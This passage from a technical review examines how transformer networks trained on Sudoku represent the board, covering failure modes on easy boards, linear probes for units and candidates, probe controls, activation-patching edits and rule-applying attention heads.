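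Ren and Liu gave the trained network much easier boards, made by blanking out one row or one cell of a completed grid. The network often found the right answer within a few rounds and then changed it to a wrong one. The answer remained stable on only about 75% of these boards. On some boards with a single blank cell, the network never produced the right grid. The architecture doesn't force the network to copy the clues into its answer, so it can change correct cells to wrong ones.

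They also tracked the error in each round. On many puzzles that the network eventually solved, the error fell quickly at first, stayed level for many rounds, and then suddenly dropped to zero. On other puzzles, the internal state stopped changing while the answer was still wrong.

To understand these wrong resting points, Ren and Liu defined a conflict score that counts the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box. In the example they plot, the wrong resting point was a shallow local minimum of this score. Moving from there towards the solution raised the score slightly before it fell to zero.

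Ren and Liu call this behaviour guessing. In their account, the network doesn't improve its answer step by step, but settles on the first stable state it reaches, which may be wrong. If so, more attempts should help, and they tried several ways to provide them:

- Solving nine relabelled copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%.
- Voting among ten versions of the network saved during training gave 64.2%.
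- Adding easier copies of the training puzzles, with some of the missing digits filled in, gave 59.9%.

Combining all three raised accuracy to 96.9%. The votes counted only runs in which the network's own stopping mechanism had ended the computation.

### How much of this is guessing?

The failures on easy boards may reflect the training data more than the network's capacity to learn rules, since they disappeared once Ren and Liu added the easier copies. The original network had trained almost entirely on going from a very hard puzzle straight to its solution, so a nearly full board was unfamiliar input. Still, a general procedure for finding the missing digit would have worked on those boards without extra training, so what the original network had learned was tied to the kind of board in its training set.

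The sudden improvement is weaker evidence. A conventional solver can also look stuck until it makes the right guess, after which ordinary deductions fill the rest of the grid. The backdoors that Giannoulis and colleagues describe are placements of this kind, although their study used random puzzles, which are easier than those in Sudoku-Extreme. Ren and Liu also found that the error falls smoothly when averaged over many puzzles, but this doesn't establish gradual reasoning, since sudden drops at different times would also produce a smooth average.

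The success of voting also depends on more than luck, because separate runs can form a majority for the right grid only if they often arrive at the same 81 digits, and blind guesses would almost never agree. The network must therefore somehow use the clues and constraints to narrow down the possibilities. The conflict score example suggests the same, though Ren and Liu caution that it would be premature to say the network minimises this score. A network could search by "guessing" in this way with or without a shared record of the board.

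The effect of relabelling is harder to reconcile with general rules. The rules of Sudoku treat all nine digits alike, so a solver that did the same would succeed or fail on all nine copies together. The network learns a separate vector for each digit. Its success on a puzzle depended on how the digits were labelled, even though its training had included relabelled copies, so some of its computation must be specific to particular digits. It may have learned separate local rules for each digit, or it may treat the digits slightly differently in ways that decide whether a difficult search succeeds.

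### Tests that would separate the hypotheses

Relabelling can also test directly for memorisation, by comparing a network's performance on puzzles from its training set with its performance on relabelled copies of them. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network would suit this test because its training data include one trace per puzzle. If it did better on the originals, the difference would measure how much it relied on stored solutions. Relabelling new puzzles should not change the average score under any hypothesis if the network trained on uniformly sampled puzzles, because the relabelled test set comes from the same distribution as the original. Ren and Liu's result is still informative because it concerns different versions of the same puzzle.

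Swapping rows can test whether a network has learned the boxes. On Norvig's board, swapping rows 1 and 2 leaves 4 as the only candidate at r5c6. Swapping rows 1 and 4 keeps the same digits in row 5 and column 6 but moves the 1 out of the central box, so both 1 and 4 become candidates. A network that ignored boxes would respond the same way at r5c6 to both swaps. Ren and Liu list legal row swaps among the ways to vary a puzzle, but report results only for relabelling.

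The Hierarchical Reasoning Model failed on nearly full boards. Trace-trained models reach such boards at the end of every puzzle they solve, but most of the digits are then their own placements. Shah and colleagues' puzzles start with at least 50 empty cells, so a puzzle with 80 clues and one empty cell would be new to their network. If the network kept a record of the board that didn't depend on whether a digit was a clue or its own placement, it should fill the last cell easily. A failure would suggest that its rules work only in familiar sequences.

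On an illegal board, a network that recalls stored solutions should answer differently from one that applies the rules. For example, adding a wrong clue to Norvig's board, a 4 at r1c6, breaks no rule immediately but leaves r5c6 without a candidate. A network that retrieves the closest stored solution should still put a 4 in r5c6, because the 32 original clues all fit that solution, whereas a network that applies the column rule should stop proposing it.

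The network already faces a version of this test when it solves ordinary puzzles. Shah and colleagues' seven strategies include both deductions in Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver and still leave more than a third of the public collection unsolved. The solver must therefore guess on at least that many puzzles, and a wrong guess produces a board with no solution. If the network couldn't recognise such boards, it would probably fail on far more than 2.5% of puzzles. A contradiction among the clues is harder, because the network has no guess to retract and no training example to follow. Neither Kniazev and Fijalkow nor Ren and Liu report results for this case.

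## What can be read from the model's outputs and activations

A solved puzzle shows only which digit the network scored highest at each step. The network's scores for the other digits, and the activations that produce those scores, contain much more information about what it has computed.

### Candidates in the output scores

Shah and colleagues looked for candidates in the scores. Their network writes a placement as a row, a column and a digit, so they could choose the cell themselves. They gave the network a partly filled board, added the row and column tokens of an empty cell, and read the logits for the digit that should come next. If their solver had k candidates for the cell, they took the network's k highest-scoring digits as its candidates and calculated

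overlap = (number of the solver's candidates in the network's top k) / k

For r1c6 on Norvig's board, the candidates are 1, 4 and 7. If the network gave its three highest scores to 1, 4 and 2, the overlap would be 2/3.

Shah and colleagues did this for every empty cell, including those that the network wouldn't have filled next. The average overlap was 93.19% on boards with 35 filled cells, 94.81% with 50 and 99.37% with 75. A network that could predict only the correct digit would do much worse. For a cell with three candidates, it would have to pick the other two at random from the remaining eight digits, for an average overlap of 50%. Training did not require this much overlap, because the network had to predict digits only for cells that the solver had just worked out.

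Some features of the measure inflate the percentages. The solver supplies k, so the measure doesn't test whether the network represents how many candidates a cell has. As the board fills up, more cells have a single candidate, and for those cells the overlap only measures whether the network's top digit is correct. Shah and colleagues also counted only puzzles that the network solved correctly.

The solver can also list fewer candidates than the row, column and box allow, because five of its strategies eliminate candidates by more complicated reasoning. Suppose the row, column and box leave four candidates for a cell and the solver has eliminated one of them. A network that used only those constraints and ranked the four at random would still average 75% overlap, so the high overlap doesn't show how many of the harder eliminations the network makes.

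Although the paper's abstract calls this method linear probing, Shah and colleagues trained no probe, so a probe can't have worked out the candidates in place of the network. But the researchers read the scores only after naming a cell, and the network may have computed that cell's candidates only then, directly from the earlier placements. If the network keeps a shared record of the board, the information should be present before a cell is named.

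### Probing the end of the clues

Kniazev and Fijalkow looked for such a record in their network's activations. They had trained the network to predict only the tokens after the clues, so any record of the clues must have developed because it helped with the solving steps.

They read the residual stream at the marker that ends the clues. Every trace contains this marker, and by then the network has received the whole puzzle but hasn't yet placed a digit. For each layer and each yes-or-no fact about the board, they trained a probe of the form

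p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of 576 activations, and training sets the 576 weights in w and the bias b, a single number. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability p that the fact is true. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained the probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280 others. The network hadn't been trained on any of these puzzles.

The probes were scored on accuracy, AUC (area under the curve) and mean squared error. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the probe's probability falls on the correct side of a threshold. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the boards. It is the chance that a board where the fact is true gets a higher score than a board where it is false, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the probability and the true answer, written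 as 0 or 1.

| Question put to the probes | Result at the end of the clues |
|---|---|
| Is this cell filled? | Perfect in layers 3 to 6 |
| Which digit does this filled cell hold? | About 80% correct at best, with an AUC of about 0.98 |
| Is this digit a candidate in this empty cell? | Perfect in layers 4 to 6, much worse in layer 8 |
| Does this unit contain this digit? | Almost perfect from layer 4 onwards |

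A digit is a candidate somewhere in a unit if and only if the unit doesn't contain it yet, because each unit must contain every digit exactly once. A probe for "row 5 still needs a 4" is therefore the probe for "row 5 contains a 4" with its sign reversed.

The results are what we would expect if the network used a unit code. The probes recover the contents of units and the candidates, but not always the digit in a particular cell. They also identify perfectly which cells are filled, which suggests that the network keeps the separate record of empty cells that a unit code needs.

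The unit probes work as well for boxes as for rows and columns. This fits Shah and colleagues' suspicion that their network was weaker on boxes because of its input format, although the two studies measured different things.

### Why the cell probes stop at about 80%

Part of the evidence against a cell code is a probe's failure to recover the digits in filled cells, so it matters whether the probe fails about as often as a unit code predicts. From a unit code, a probe can narrow the digit in a filled cell to those that its row, column and box all contain. On Norvig's board, this leaves one digit for 14 of the 32 clues, two for another 14, and three for the other four. Choosing at random among the remaining digits would be right (14 + 14/2 + 4/3)/32 ≈ 70% of the time.

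On boards with fewer clues, a wrong digit is less likely to appear in all three units. If we treat the clues as a random selection of cells from the completed grid, we estimate that such a guess would be right about 69% of the time with 31 clues and 81% with 24. Shah and colleagues' puzzles, which come from the same public collection, have at most 31 clues. The measured 80% is therefore about what a unit code would allow, though the comparison depends on how many clues the test puzzles had.

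A shortage of data could also have lowered the score. On a board with 24 clues, a given cell is filled only 30% of the time. A probe for its contents would have about 1,500 useful training boards, or 170 for each digit, with 577 parameters to fit, while the unit probes could use all 5,120 boards. Kniazev and Fijalkow had set aside 150,000 test puzzles, so training the cell probes on more of them would show whether more data raises the score above 80%.

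Even if a cell's contents are missing from the activations at the end of the clues, the network hasn't necessarily lost them. The clue tokens remain in the sequence, and attention heads at later positions can attend to them. For example, the network can get the 1 in r4c4 from the token "1 at r4c4" without having copied it to the end of the clues. The probes therefore describe the summary the network builds at one position, and the full board may still be available elsewhere.

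### The measured angles

The directions of the candidate probes provide evidence that doesn't rely on a probe failing. As worked out earlier, the three codes predict different cosines between the directions for the same digit in two cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured these cosines in the third to eighth layers. The table compares three of these layers with the predictions, using the cell-code figures for empty cells. Where an entry gives a range, it covers the different kinds of pair in that row of the table, such as cells that share only a Sudoku row and cells that share only a box.

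| Relation between the cells | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Unit code | Cell code | Independent candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared units | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0 |
| One shared unit | 0.31 to 0.56 | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Same band or stack, no shared unit | 0.10 to 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

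In layer 6, the cosines for cells that share units rule out independent candidates. That leaves the unit code and the cell code, which can be distinguished using the band and stack pairs. Their cosine is about 0.055, far closer to the 0 expected under the unit code than to the 0.30 expected under the cell code.

However, the average cosine for these pairs isn't exactly 0, and it is clearly higher than for unrelated cells. This may be because the candidate directions have a small component from a cell code. If that component were orthogonal to the rest, it would account for about 0.055/0.30, or 18%, of their squared length. This is an upper estimate, because the same mixture would give unrelated cells a slightly positive cosine, but theirs is slightly negative.

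In layer 6, the cosines for cells that share only a row, only a column or only a box also add up to about 1, as expected under a unit code with orthogonal directions. Under such a code, the cosine for two cells that share only a row is the row's share of the candidate direction's squared length, and likewise for columns and boxes, so the three should add up to 1 even if the probe weights the units unequally. The measured cosines are 0.339 for rows, 0.326 for columns and 0.340 for boxes, for a total of 1.005. The probes evidently give the three kinds of unit almost equal weight.

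The network's final matrix, which turns activations into logits, has a similar structure, with one vector for each placement. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the vectors for the same digit in two cells of the same row have a cosine similarity of about 0.20, and the similarity is almost the same for columns. It rises to about 0.37 if the cells also share a box. Placements that share neither a digit nor a row, column or box have a similarity of almost exactly 0.

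These vectors are part of the network's weights, and they show that it has learned which placement tokens belong together. The arrangement is useful for applying the rules because, once row 5 contains a 4, a single change to the activations can lower the scores of all the remaining 4s in that row. The grouping by box is weaker, with a cosine similarity of 0.07 between the vectors for placing the same digit in two cells that share only a box.

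### From the fourth layer to the last

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested how well probes trained on one layer work on others and found a sharp transition at layer 4, rather than a gradual change across all eight layers. They interpret this transition as the boundary between the layers that build the record and those that use it. Some transfer between the later layers is to be expected, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction can persist once an earlier layer has written it.

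The cosines become more regular over the same layers. In layer 3, cells that share only a box have a cosine of 0.56, compared with 0.31 for cells that share only a column, and the three cosines that should sum to 1 sum to 1.26. By layer 6 these differences have almost disappeared. The early layers may collect information about boxes faster than about columns, but the candidate probes aren't yet perfect in layer 3, so their directions are less reliable there.

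At layer 8, the unit probes are still almost perfect, but the candidate probes get much worse, even though a cell's candidates follow from its units. This may be because a unit probe can be right by a large or a small margin, while a candidate probe adds up the scores of three units. Suppose a digit's scores for one cell's units are 0.2, −1 and −1, where a positive score means that the unit contains the digit. The digit is excluded, and the sum is −1.8. In another cell, all three scores are −0.2, so the digit is a candidate, but the sum is higher, at −0.6. All six unit scores have the right sign, but no threshold on the sum gives the right answer for both cells.

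The cosines also change in layer 8, rising to 0.22 for pairs in the same band or stack, which is closer to what a cell code would produce than a unit code. Probes that no longer work well can point in directions unrelated to how the network stores candidates, so this rise is not good evidence that the network switches codes. The network computes its first placement from the activations at this same marker, so by the last layer the chosen cell and digit may have partly replaced the summary of the board.

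### The same directions later in the solution

Kniazev and Fijalkow then tested whether the record keeps the same form while the network solves the puzzle. They applied the unit probes they had trained at the end of the clues, without retraining, to every later position in 1,280 solutions. The probes' scores still separated the digits that a unit contained from those it lacked throughout the solutions. The AUC stayed at about 1 for layers 4 to 7 and fell only to about 0.98 for layer 8.

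Accuracy nevertheless fell, and the mean squared error rose steeply as the board filled up. For layer 8 it was close to 1 by the end, so the probes gave confident but wrong predictions for almost every fact. The ranking can be perfect while the error is large if all the scores shift by a similar amount. For example, a probe might score absent digits at −2 and present ones at 2 at the end of the clues. If the scores later shift to −6 and −2, the ranking is unchanged, but a threshold at 0 labels every digit absent.

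Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the errors mainly to the probes' fixed biases. A digit is a candidate in about 40% of cases at the start but only about 10% after 30 steps, so a bias learned at the start doesn't suit later steps. The change in frequency can't be the whole explanation, because with scores as well separated as −2 and 2, a threshold at 0 would work however common each answer was. The scores themselves must have shifted, possibly because the probes learned their biases on a special marker, whereas most later positions hold placement tokens, which may add a different constant to the activations.

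The stable ranking shows that the same directions remain informative from the first step to the last, which is good evidence that they are as general as a shared record should be. It is less clear how the rest of the network handles the shift. The shift would affect a neuron with a fixed threshold in the same way as the probes, unless the neuron's other inputs compensated for it. Kniazev and Fijalkow also edited these directions to see whether the next placement changed, which is a more direct test than any probe of whether the network uses them.

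### How much a perfect score is worth

Before giving a network credit for a probe's score, we need to know how well the same kind of probe would do without the network. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score obtainable from a simple description of the input, and a ceiling, the best score obtainable from the full input. The useful quantity is then

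(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, a classifier that uses which player placed each disc but ignores flips correctly labels 80% of squares as black, white or empty. The linear probe for those labels scored only 74%, which is achievable without any information about flips. For the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the same baseline scores 81% and the linear probe reached 99%. Garg calculates that the probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

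The same test is much harder to pass in Sudoku. We can write the clues as a list of 729 numbers, one for each possible placement, with a 1 for each clue and a 0 for everything else. This list is a cell code, so a linear probe on it could answer all four of Kniazev and Fijalkow's questions perfectly, without any neural network. The floor is therefore already 100%, and probes on the network's activations can't do better. Li and colleagues faced the same problem in Othello. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so they didn't test it separately.

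The perfect unit probes therefore show that the network brings the clues together at one position, but not that it computes anything difficult from them. The contrast between the unit and cell probes is more informative, because the input contains the contents of cells and units equally clearly, while the network's summary seems to keep only the contents of units intact. The cosines support the same conclusion, since the list of clues gives no reason to expect the unit code's angles rather than the cell code's.

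That contrast should disappear in an untrained network. Its random weights would also mix the clues at the marker, but nothing would make them favour the nine cells of a real row over any other nine. If untrained activations showed the same contrast, it would have to come from how the questions are posed, for example because choosing among nine digits is harder than answering yes or no.

Li and colleagues, and later Nanda and colleagues, included an untrained network for comparison in their Othello studies. Karvonen (2024) did the same for chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He measured his probes by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that penalises both missed pieces and false alarms. The score was at least 0.97 for every type of piece in a trained eight-layer network, but ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 in an untrained network of the same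 size. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no such comparison, although it would require training only the probes.

They also report no control tasks, which test how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it from a language model's activations. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network probe had almost the same accuracy on the real task but a selectivity of only 4.5 points. When selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe has relied on spurious features (*Understanding AI from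 the Inside*, 2026).

Memorisation of this kind is less of a concern in Sudoku because whole boards almost never repeat, whereas Hewitt and Liang's probes could memorise labels for words that occurred in both training and testing. The greater risk is that a probe works out the contents of a unit (a row, column or box) by combining separate cell entries. False units, groups of nine cells chosen without regard to the rules, would provide a control. If the model encodes the board only cell by cell, a probe should detect a 4 in a false unit as easily as in a real row. Probes for false units should make mistakes if the model instead encodes the contents of each real unit, as the probes for single cells do.

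Another control would account for the number of clues, since a board with more clues has more digits in its units. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning helps to predict the label. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than this control. The Sudoku equivalent would shuffle the labels among boards with the same number of clues. The unit probes are so accurate that they would almost certainly pass, so the false units would be a more useful test.

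### After a failed guess

Once the network retracts a guess, the list of placements no longer matches the board exactly. The failed placements remain in the sequence, so a probe that added up all the tokens would still count them. To represent the current board, the network has to cancel the placements that no longer apply. A probe that correctly recovered the board after a retraction would therefore show that the network does more than gather its input.

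There is one published example of how the record in Kniazev and Fijalkow's network changes during such a retraction. The network had run out of simple deductions and had to guess in r6c7, where the candidates were 1 and 5. The unit probe for column 7 and the digit 5 gave these readings:

1. When the network wrote the marker for its first guess, the probe showed that 5 was still possible in column 7.
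2. The network placed a 5 in r6c7, reached a contradiction several steps later and retracted the branch. At the marker for its next guess, the probe showed 5 as excluded from column 7, although the column no longer contained one.
3. As soon as the network placed a 1 in r6c7, the probe showed 5 as possible in column 7 again.

The exclusion may temporarily keep the network from repeating the failed guess. A unit code has no entry for "not 5 in r6c7", so the network might mark the whole column instead. That mark would be false, since column 7 still needs a 5 in another cell, but it would do little harm if it lasted only until the network had tried the other digit. The direction would then mean something closer to "don't place a 5 in this column now" than "this column contains a 5".

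Alternatively, the network may be slow to clear the old 5 from its record. If the network instead stores a record of its guess, only the guessed digit should still appear as excluded at the next guess marker. If it is slow to clear the board, the digits it placed after the guess in the failed branch should appear as excluded too. A single example can't decide between these explanations, but the same probes could be run on every retraction in the test puzzles.

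## Changing the internal board record and watching the next move

A probe can read a fact from a network's activations even if no later part of the network uses it. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at others, where its result may not be used. A fact can also be readable because it correlates with something the network does use.

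Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear case in arithmetic. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and mod B means the remainder after division by B. In base 16, 255 has two digits that are each worth 15, so the answer is 15 for both D = 0 and D = 1. The networks solved 99.83% of new problems. Linear probes could also recover the intermediate steps in the formula. At the token for D, they predicted the rounded-down quotient ⌊N / B^D⌋ with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

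Darade and Thorat then tested whether the answer depended on that quotient. As the network solved one problem, they replaced what the answer positions read from the D token with what those positions read from it in a second problem. If the second problem differed only in N or only in B, the network still gave its original answer every time. If it differed only in D, the network gave the second problem's answer in 99.84% of cases. The answer positions therefore took D from that token and ignored the quotient. The test covers only this route, so the network may still compute a quotient elsewhere.

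Kniazev and Fijalkow's unit probes leave the same possibility open for Sudoku. They edited the record that the probes read and looked at the network's next move to find out whether it uses that record.

### Transplanting one placement

Norvig's easy board starts with three naked singles: 4 at r5c6, 1 at r5c7 and 4 at r9c4. Suppose the network is about to place the 4 at r5c6. After that move, row 5, column 6 and the central box all contain a 4, so the network should no longer propose that placement. Kniazev and Fijalkow copy only these changes to the row, column and box into the activations from before the move.

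They did this for 300 board states. In each, they took a placement that the network was about to make, which we can call the target, and recorded the activations before and after the network made it. Write h for the activations before the move, h⁺ for those one move later, and ŵ(u, d) for the probe direction for unit u and digit d, scaled to length 1. If the three directions are close to orthogonal, the edit amounts to

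h′ = h + Σ [(h⁺ − h) · ŵ(u, d)] ŵ(u, d)

where the sum runs over the target's row, column and box. The expression in square brackets measures how far the move shifted the activations along one direction. For example, if the component for "row 5 contains a 4" rises from −2 to 3, the edit adds five times that direction. The other 573 dimensions stay as they were. The size of the edit comes from the network's own activations, so the researchers don't have to choose how hard to push.

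If the network uses the unit record, it should now treat 4 at r5c6 as illegal. It should still be able to place the 1 at r5c7 or the 4 at r9c4, because neither move depends on the three changed entries.

### What happened at each layer

Before the edit, the target had an average logit of 16.82. The table gives the results for edits at different depths and uses Kniazev and Fijalkow's layer labels.

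| Layer label | Average drop in the target's logit | Logit after the edit | Top choice changed | New top choice legal on the original board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.98 | 2.85 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 1 | 8.72 | 8.10 | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 15.05 | 1.77 | 99.3% | 72.3% |
| 3 | 23.73 | −6.90 | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 24.77 | −7.94 | 99.7% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 22.12 | −5.30 | 99.7% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 21.78 | −4.95 | 99.7% | 59.7% |
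| 7 | 19.24 | −2.41 | 99.3% | 60.7% |

If the other logits stayed the same, the smallest of these drops would divide the target's odds by about 6,000 and the largest by more than 50 billion. But the other logits may have moved too, and adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The target's drop relative to the other plausible moves would be a more useful figure.

The change in the top choice shows that the target's probability fell relative to that of at least one other token. On many boards this is an easy test to pass. The training solver writes naked singles in random order, so on Norvig's board the network should give all three naked singles about the same probability, and a small intervention could change which one ranks first.

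As the last column shows, the edited network's top choice was legal 60% to 76% of the time. A random choice would be legal only 22% of the time, since 159 of the 729 possible placements on Norvig's board are legal, so the edit didn't simply make the network's choices random. Still, about 24% to 40% of its top choices were illegal, and a network that solves 97.5% of puzzles can't often make such choices without an edit.

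Legality on the original board is also a slightly odd standard. A 4 at r5c3 is legal on Norvig's board, so it would count as a success, even though row 5 already has a 4 in the edited record. Scoring the new choice against the edited board would show more directly whether the network had followed the edit.

### Why do the earliest edits work?

The edits at layers 0 to 2 lowered the target's logit by about 9 to 15, although the unit probes become almost perfect only at layer 4. If the network responds to a change in the unit record, an edit made before that record is complete should have less effect. Later layers could also reread the clue tokens and overwrite the edit.

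The effect does grow sharply in the middle of the network, from 15.05 at label 2 to 23.73 at label 3. The standard errors are about 0.3, so sampling error can't explain the jump. Its position is less certain, because the labels here run from 0 to 7, while those for the probe results go up to 8. If label 0 means the first layer, the jump comes at the fourth layer, where the unit probes become almost perfect. If it means the activations before the first layer, the jump comes one layer before the probes reach that point.

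The early effect may mean that part of the record already exists, as the overlapping candidate directions in layer 3 suggest. An imperfect probe can still point partly along a direction the network uses.

The edit could also carry information about the latest token. One move later, the last token is the target placement. In the early layers, the activations at that position probably still resemble the token's own vector, so the transplant may copy part of "4 at r5c6" into the earlier state. The later layers would then process it much as they process a real placement. If so, the network would be responding to the right fact, but the early-layer result wouldn't be evidence that it stores the fact by unit.

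A less favourable explanation is that the edit is large enough to damage the computation, whatever the edited directions encode. If damage accounts for the early drops, it may also account for some of the drop of almost 25 at label 4. We can't correct for this by subtracting the early figure from the later one, because the size of the transplanted change may differ between layers.

### A cell that can only be 8

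Kniazev also describes a simpler edit on a single board, which shows where the probability goes. The board had one naked single, at r2c6. That cell's row contained 1 and 6, its column contained 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its box contained 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which left only 8. The network gave "8 at r2c6" a probability of almost 1.

Kniazev then subtracted a multiple of the probe direction for row 2 and the digit 8 from the activations after layer 4, in effect marking row 2 as already having an 8. The probability of 8 at r2c6 became tiny, as expected under the unit code. But most of the probability moved to other digits in r2c6, all of them illegal, rather than to other cells. The equivalent edits for column 6 and for the box had the same result.

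Kniazev suggests that the network has one circuit for where to play and another for what to play. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose each logit is a cell score plus a digit score. The cell r2c6 has a score of 10, because the network has found a naked single there, and every other cell has a score of 0. In r2c6, the 8 has a digit score of 5, for a total of 15, and the other digits have digit scores of −3, for totals of 7. A legal digit elsewhere has a total of 5. If the edit lowers the 8's digit score to −8, its total falls to 2, and the highest totals are then the 7s of the illegal digits in r2c6.

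The network's final matrix would make such a split easy to implement. Its vectors for two different digits in the same cell have an average cosine similarity of 0.22, so a single change to the activations can raise the scores of all nine digits in a cell together.

The split could also explain many of the illegal choices among the 300 board states. If the target is the only naked single, the cell score may still make the network choose that cell, where no legal digit remains. If there are several naked singles, the network can choose another one. Sorting the 300 states by the number of naked singles would test this. The share of legal choices also falls from 76.3% to about 60% in the later layers, perhaps because the network has less computation left to pick another cell.

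In the edited record, however, r2c6 has no candidates, so it is no longer a naked single. A circuit that counted candidates from this record should stop favouring the cell. Either the network chooses the cell partly from other information, or its detector doesn't distinguish one candidate from none. In the solver's traces, a cell without candidates leads to a retraction, but the network in this example hadn't made a guess to retract.

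The network behaved differently five moves later, when no naked singles were left and it spread its probability over several hidden singles. One of these was 4 at r5c9, the only possible place for a 4 in its row, column and box. Kniazev edited the direction for column 9 and the digit 4. The probabilities of other correct placements rose, but the network also began to propose 4 at r5c8.

The new proposal, a 4 in r5c8, is wrong but fits the edit quite well. In the edited record, column 9 has a 4 and row 5 still needs one, and r5c8 is in row 5 but outside column 9. The move has to break some other constraint, because r5c9 was the only place for a 4 in row 5. General damage would be unlikely to produce such a specific error, though a single board is not much evidence.

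### Did the edit use the right mechanism?

An edit can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that editing can easily create activations the network would never produce itself. Suppose its natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point in the disc with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc, as far as √2 × r from the centre.

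Grant and colleagues also tested three common editing methods on real networks and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these changes are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others may activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and these pathways can produce the output the researcher hoped to see.

The Sudoku edits create unnatural states too. After the transplant on Norvig's board, the unit record would imply 33 placed digits, while the separate record of filled cells would still show 32. Kniazev's edits to single units are even more unusual. If he marks an 8 as placed in row 2 alone, the record shows one more 8 in the band's three rows than in its three boxes. He also has to choose a multiplier for his edits. He reports that the same value worked across puzzles and units, but this doesn't show whether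 an edit of the same size in an irrelevant direction would also change the move.

A comparison with random directions would test whether the network is fragile to edits in general. Rodrigues and Kang included this control for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and found that removing the probe directions did no more damage than removing the same number of random ones. The control is fairly easy to pass, however, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any given unit direction, so an edit along it would hardly alter the unit record. Passing would show that the probe directions matter more than most directions, but not that the network uses them as a record of what each unit contains.

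A stricter control would copy the row 5, column 6 and central box components for the digit 6 instead of 4, again from the state after the network places its 4. Placing a 4 doesn't change which units contain a 6, so this edit should have almost no effect. If it also lowered the score of 4 at r5c6, the cause would have to be some other difference between the two positions. Such differences exist, since the probes' scores shift between the end of the clues and later positions. Running this control on the early layers would help explain the drops of 9 to 15.

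The target's logit one move later would provide another reference point. The placement really is illegal by then, so an edit that only updates the record should lower the logit to about the same level. A much lower logit would suggest that the edit also changes something else.

Kniazev and Fijalkow report none of these controls for the transplant, and they acknowledge that their causal evidence for the unit directions comes from a single patching protocol. They did compare affected and unaffected parts of the board when they removed attention heads and neurons. The transplant makes it likely that the network uses information along these directions, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the unit record itself.

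An edit that leads the model to a new placement would be more convincing than one that suppresses an existing choice. On Norvig's board, r1c1 has the candidates 4 and 5, and the solution has a 4 there. Suppose we add a false clue, 4 at r1c2, to a second version of the puzzle. This breaks no rule immediately, but it leaves 5 as the only candidate at r1c1. We could then copy the components for the digit 4 in row 1, column 2 and the top left box from the second version into the original. We would read both versions at the marker that ends the clues, so that the token type is the same.

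The placement 4 at r5c6 shares no unit with the false clue, so the network should still rate it highly, which makes it a control for the wrong unit as well. The network should also begin to propose 5 at r1c1, even though the actual clues lead to a 4 there. General damage to the network would not explain a shift to that particular wrong digit.

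## Attention heads and neurons that apply the rules

Editing the unit record changes the network's next move, but doesn't show which parts of the network produce that record or use it to place a digit. Kniazev and Fijalkow looked for those parts among the attention heads and the neurons of the last MLP. They found heads that lower the scores of digits already present in one region of the board, and neurons that each detect a naked single in one cell.

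### Measuring what one component adds

Direct logit attribution applies the network's final matrix to the vector that one head or neuron adds to the residual stream. If the component adds v, its direct contribution to the logit of placement t is

contribution = (u_t · v) / s

Here u_t, the output vector of t, is t's row in the final matrix, and s is the number by which the last normalisation step divides the stream.

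The logit lens applies the same matrix to the whole stream partway through the network. It shows what the network would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects, such as when a head in layer 4 changes what a neuron in layer 8 computes. Ablation captures both direct and indirect effects, so Kniazev and Fijalkow used it to check what they found.

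### Heads that cover one region

At the marker that ends the clues, some heads in the middle layers attend mostly to clues in one part of the board. One head in layer 4 attends to columns 4 to 6 (a stack), one in layer 5 to rows 7 to 9 (a band), and one in layer 6 to the central box.

Kniazev and Fijalkow measured what such a head writes by sorting puzzles by whether a column in its stack already contained a given digit. If it did, the head lowered the digit's logit in every cell of that column and raised it slightly in the stack's other two columns. If the digit was missing, the head raised the digit's logit throughout the column. They found the same pattern in heads that attend to rows and boxes.

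On Norvig's easy board, the head for columns 4 to 6 would have 14 clues to attend to. Column 6 contains 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, so the head should lower those digits at r5c6 and raise 1, 4 and 7. The head for the central box should lower 1 and 7, and a similar head for rows 4 to 6 should lower 7 again, leaving 4 as the only digit that none of the three heads lowers.

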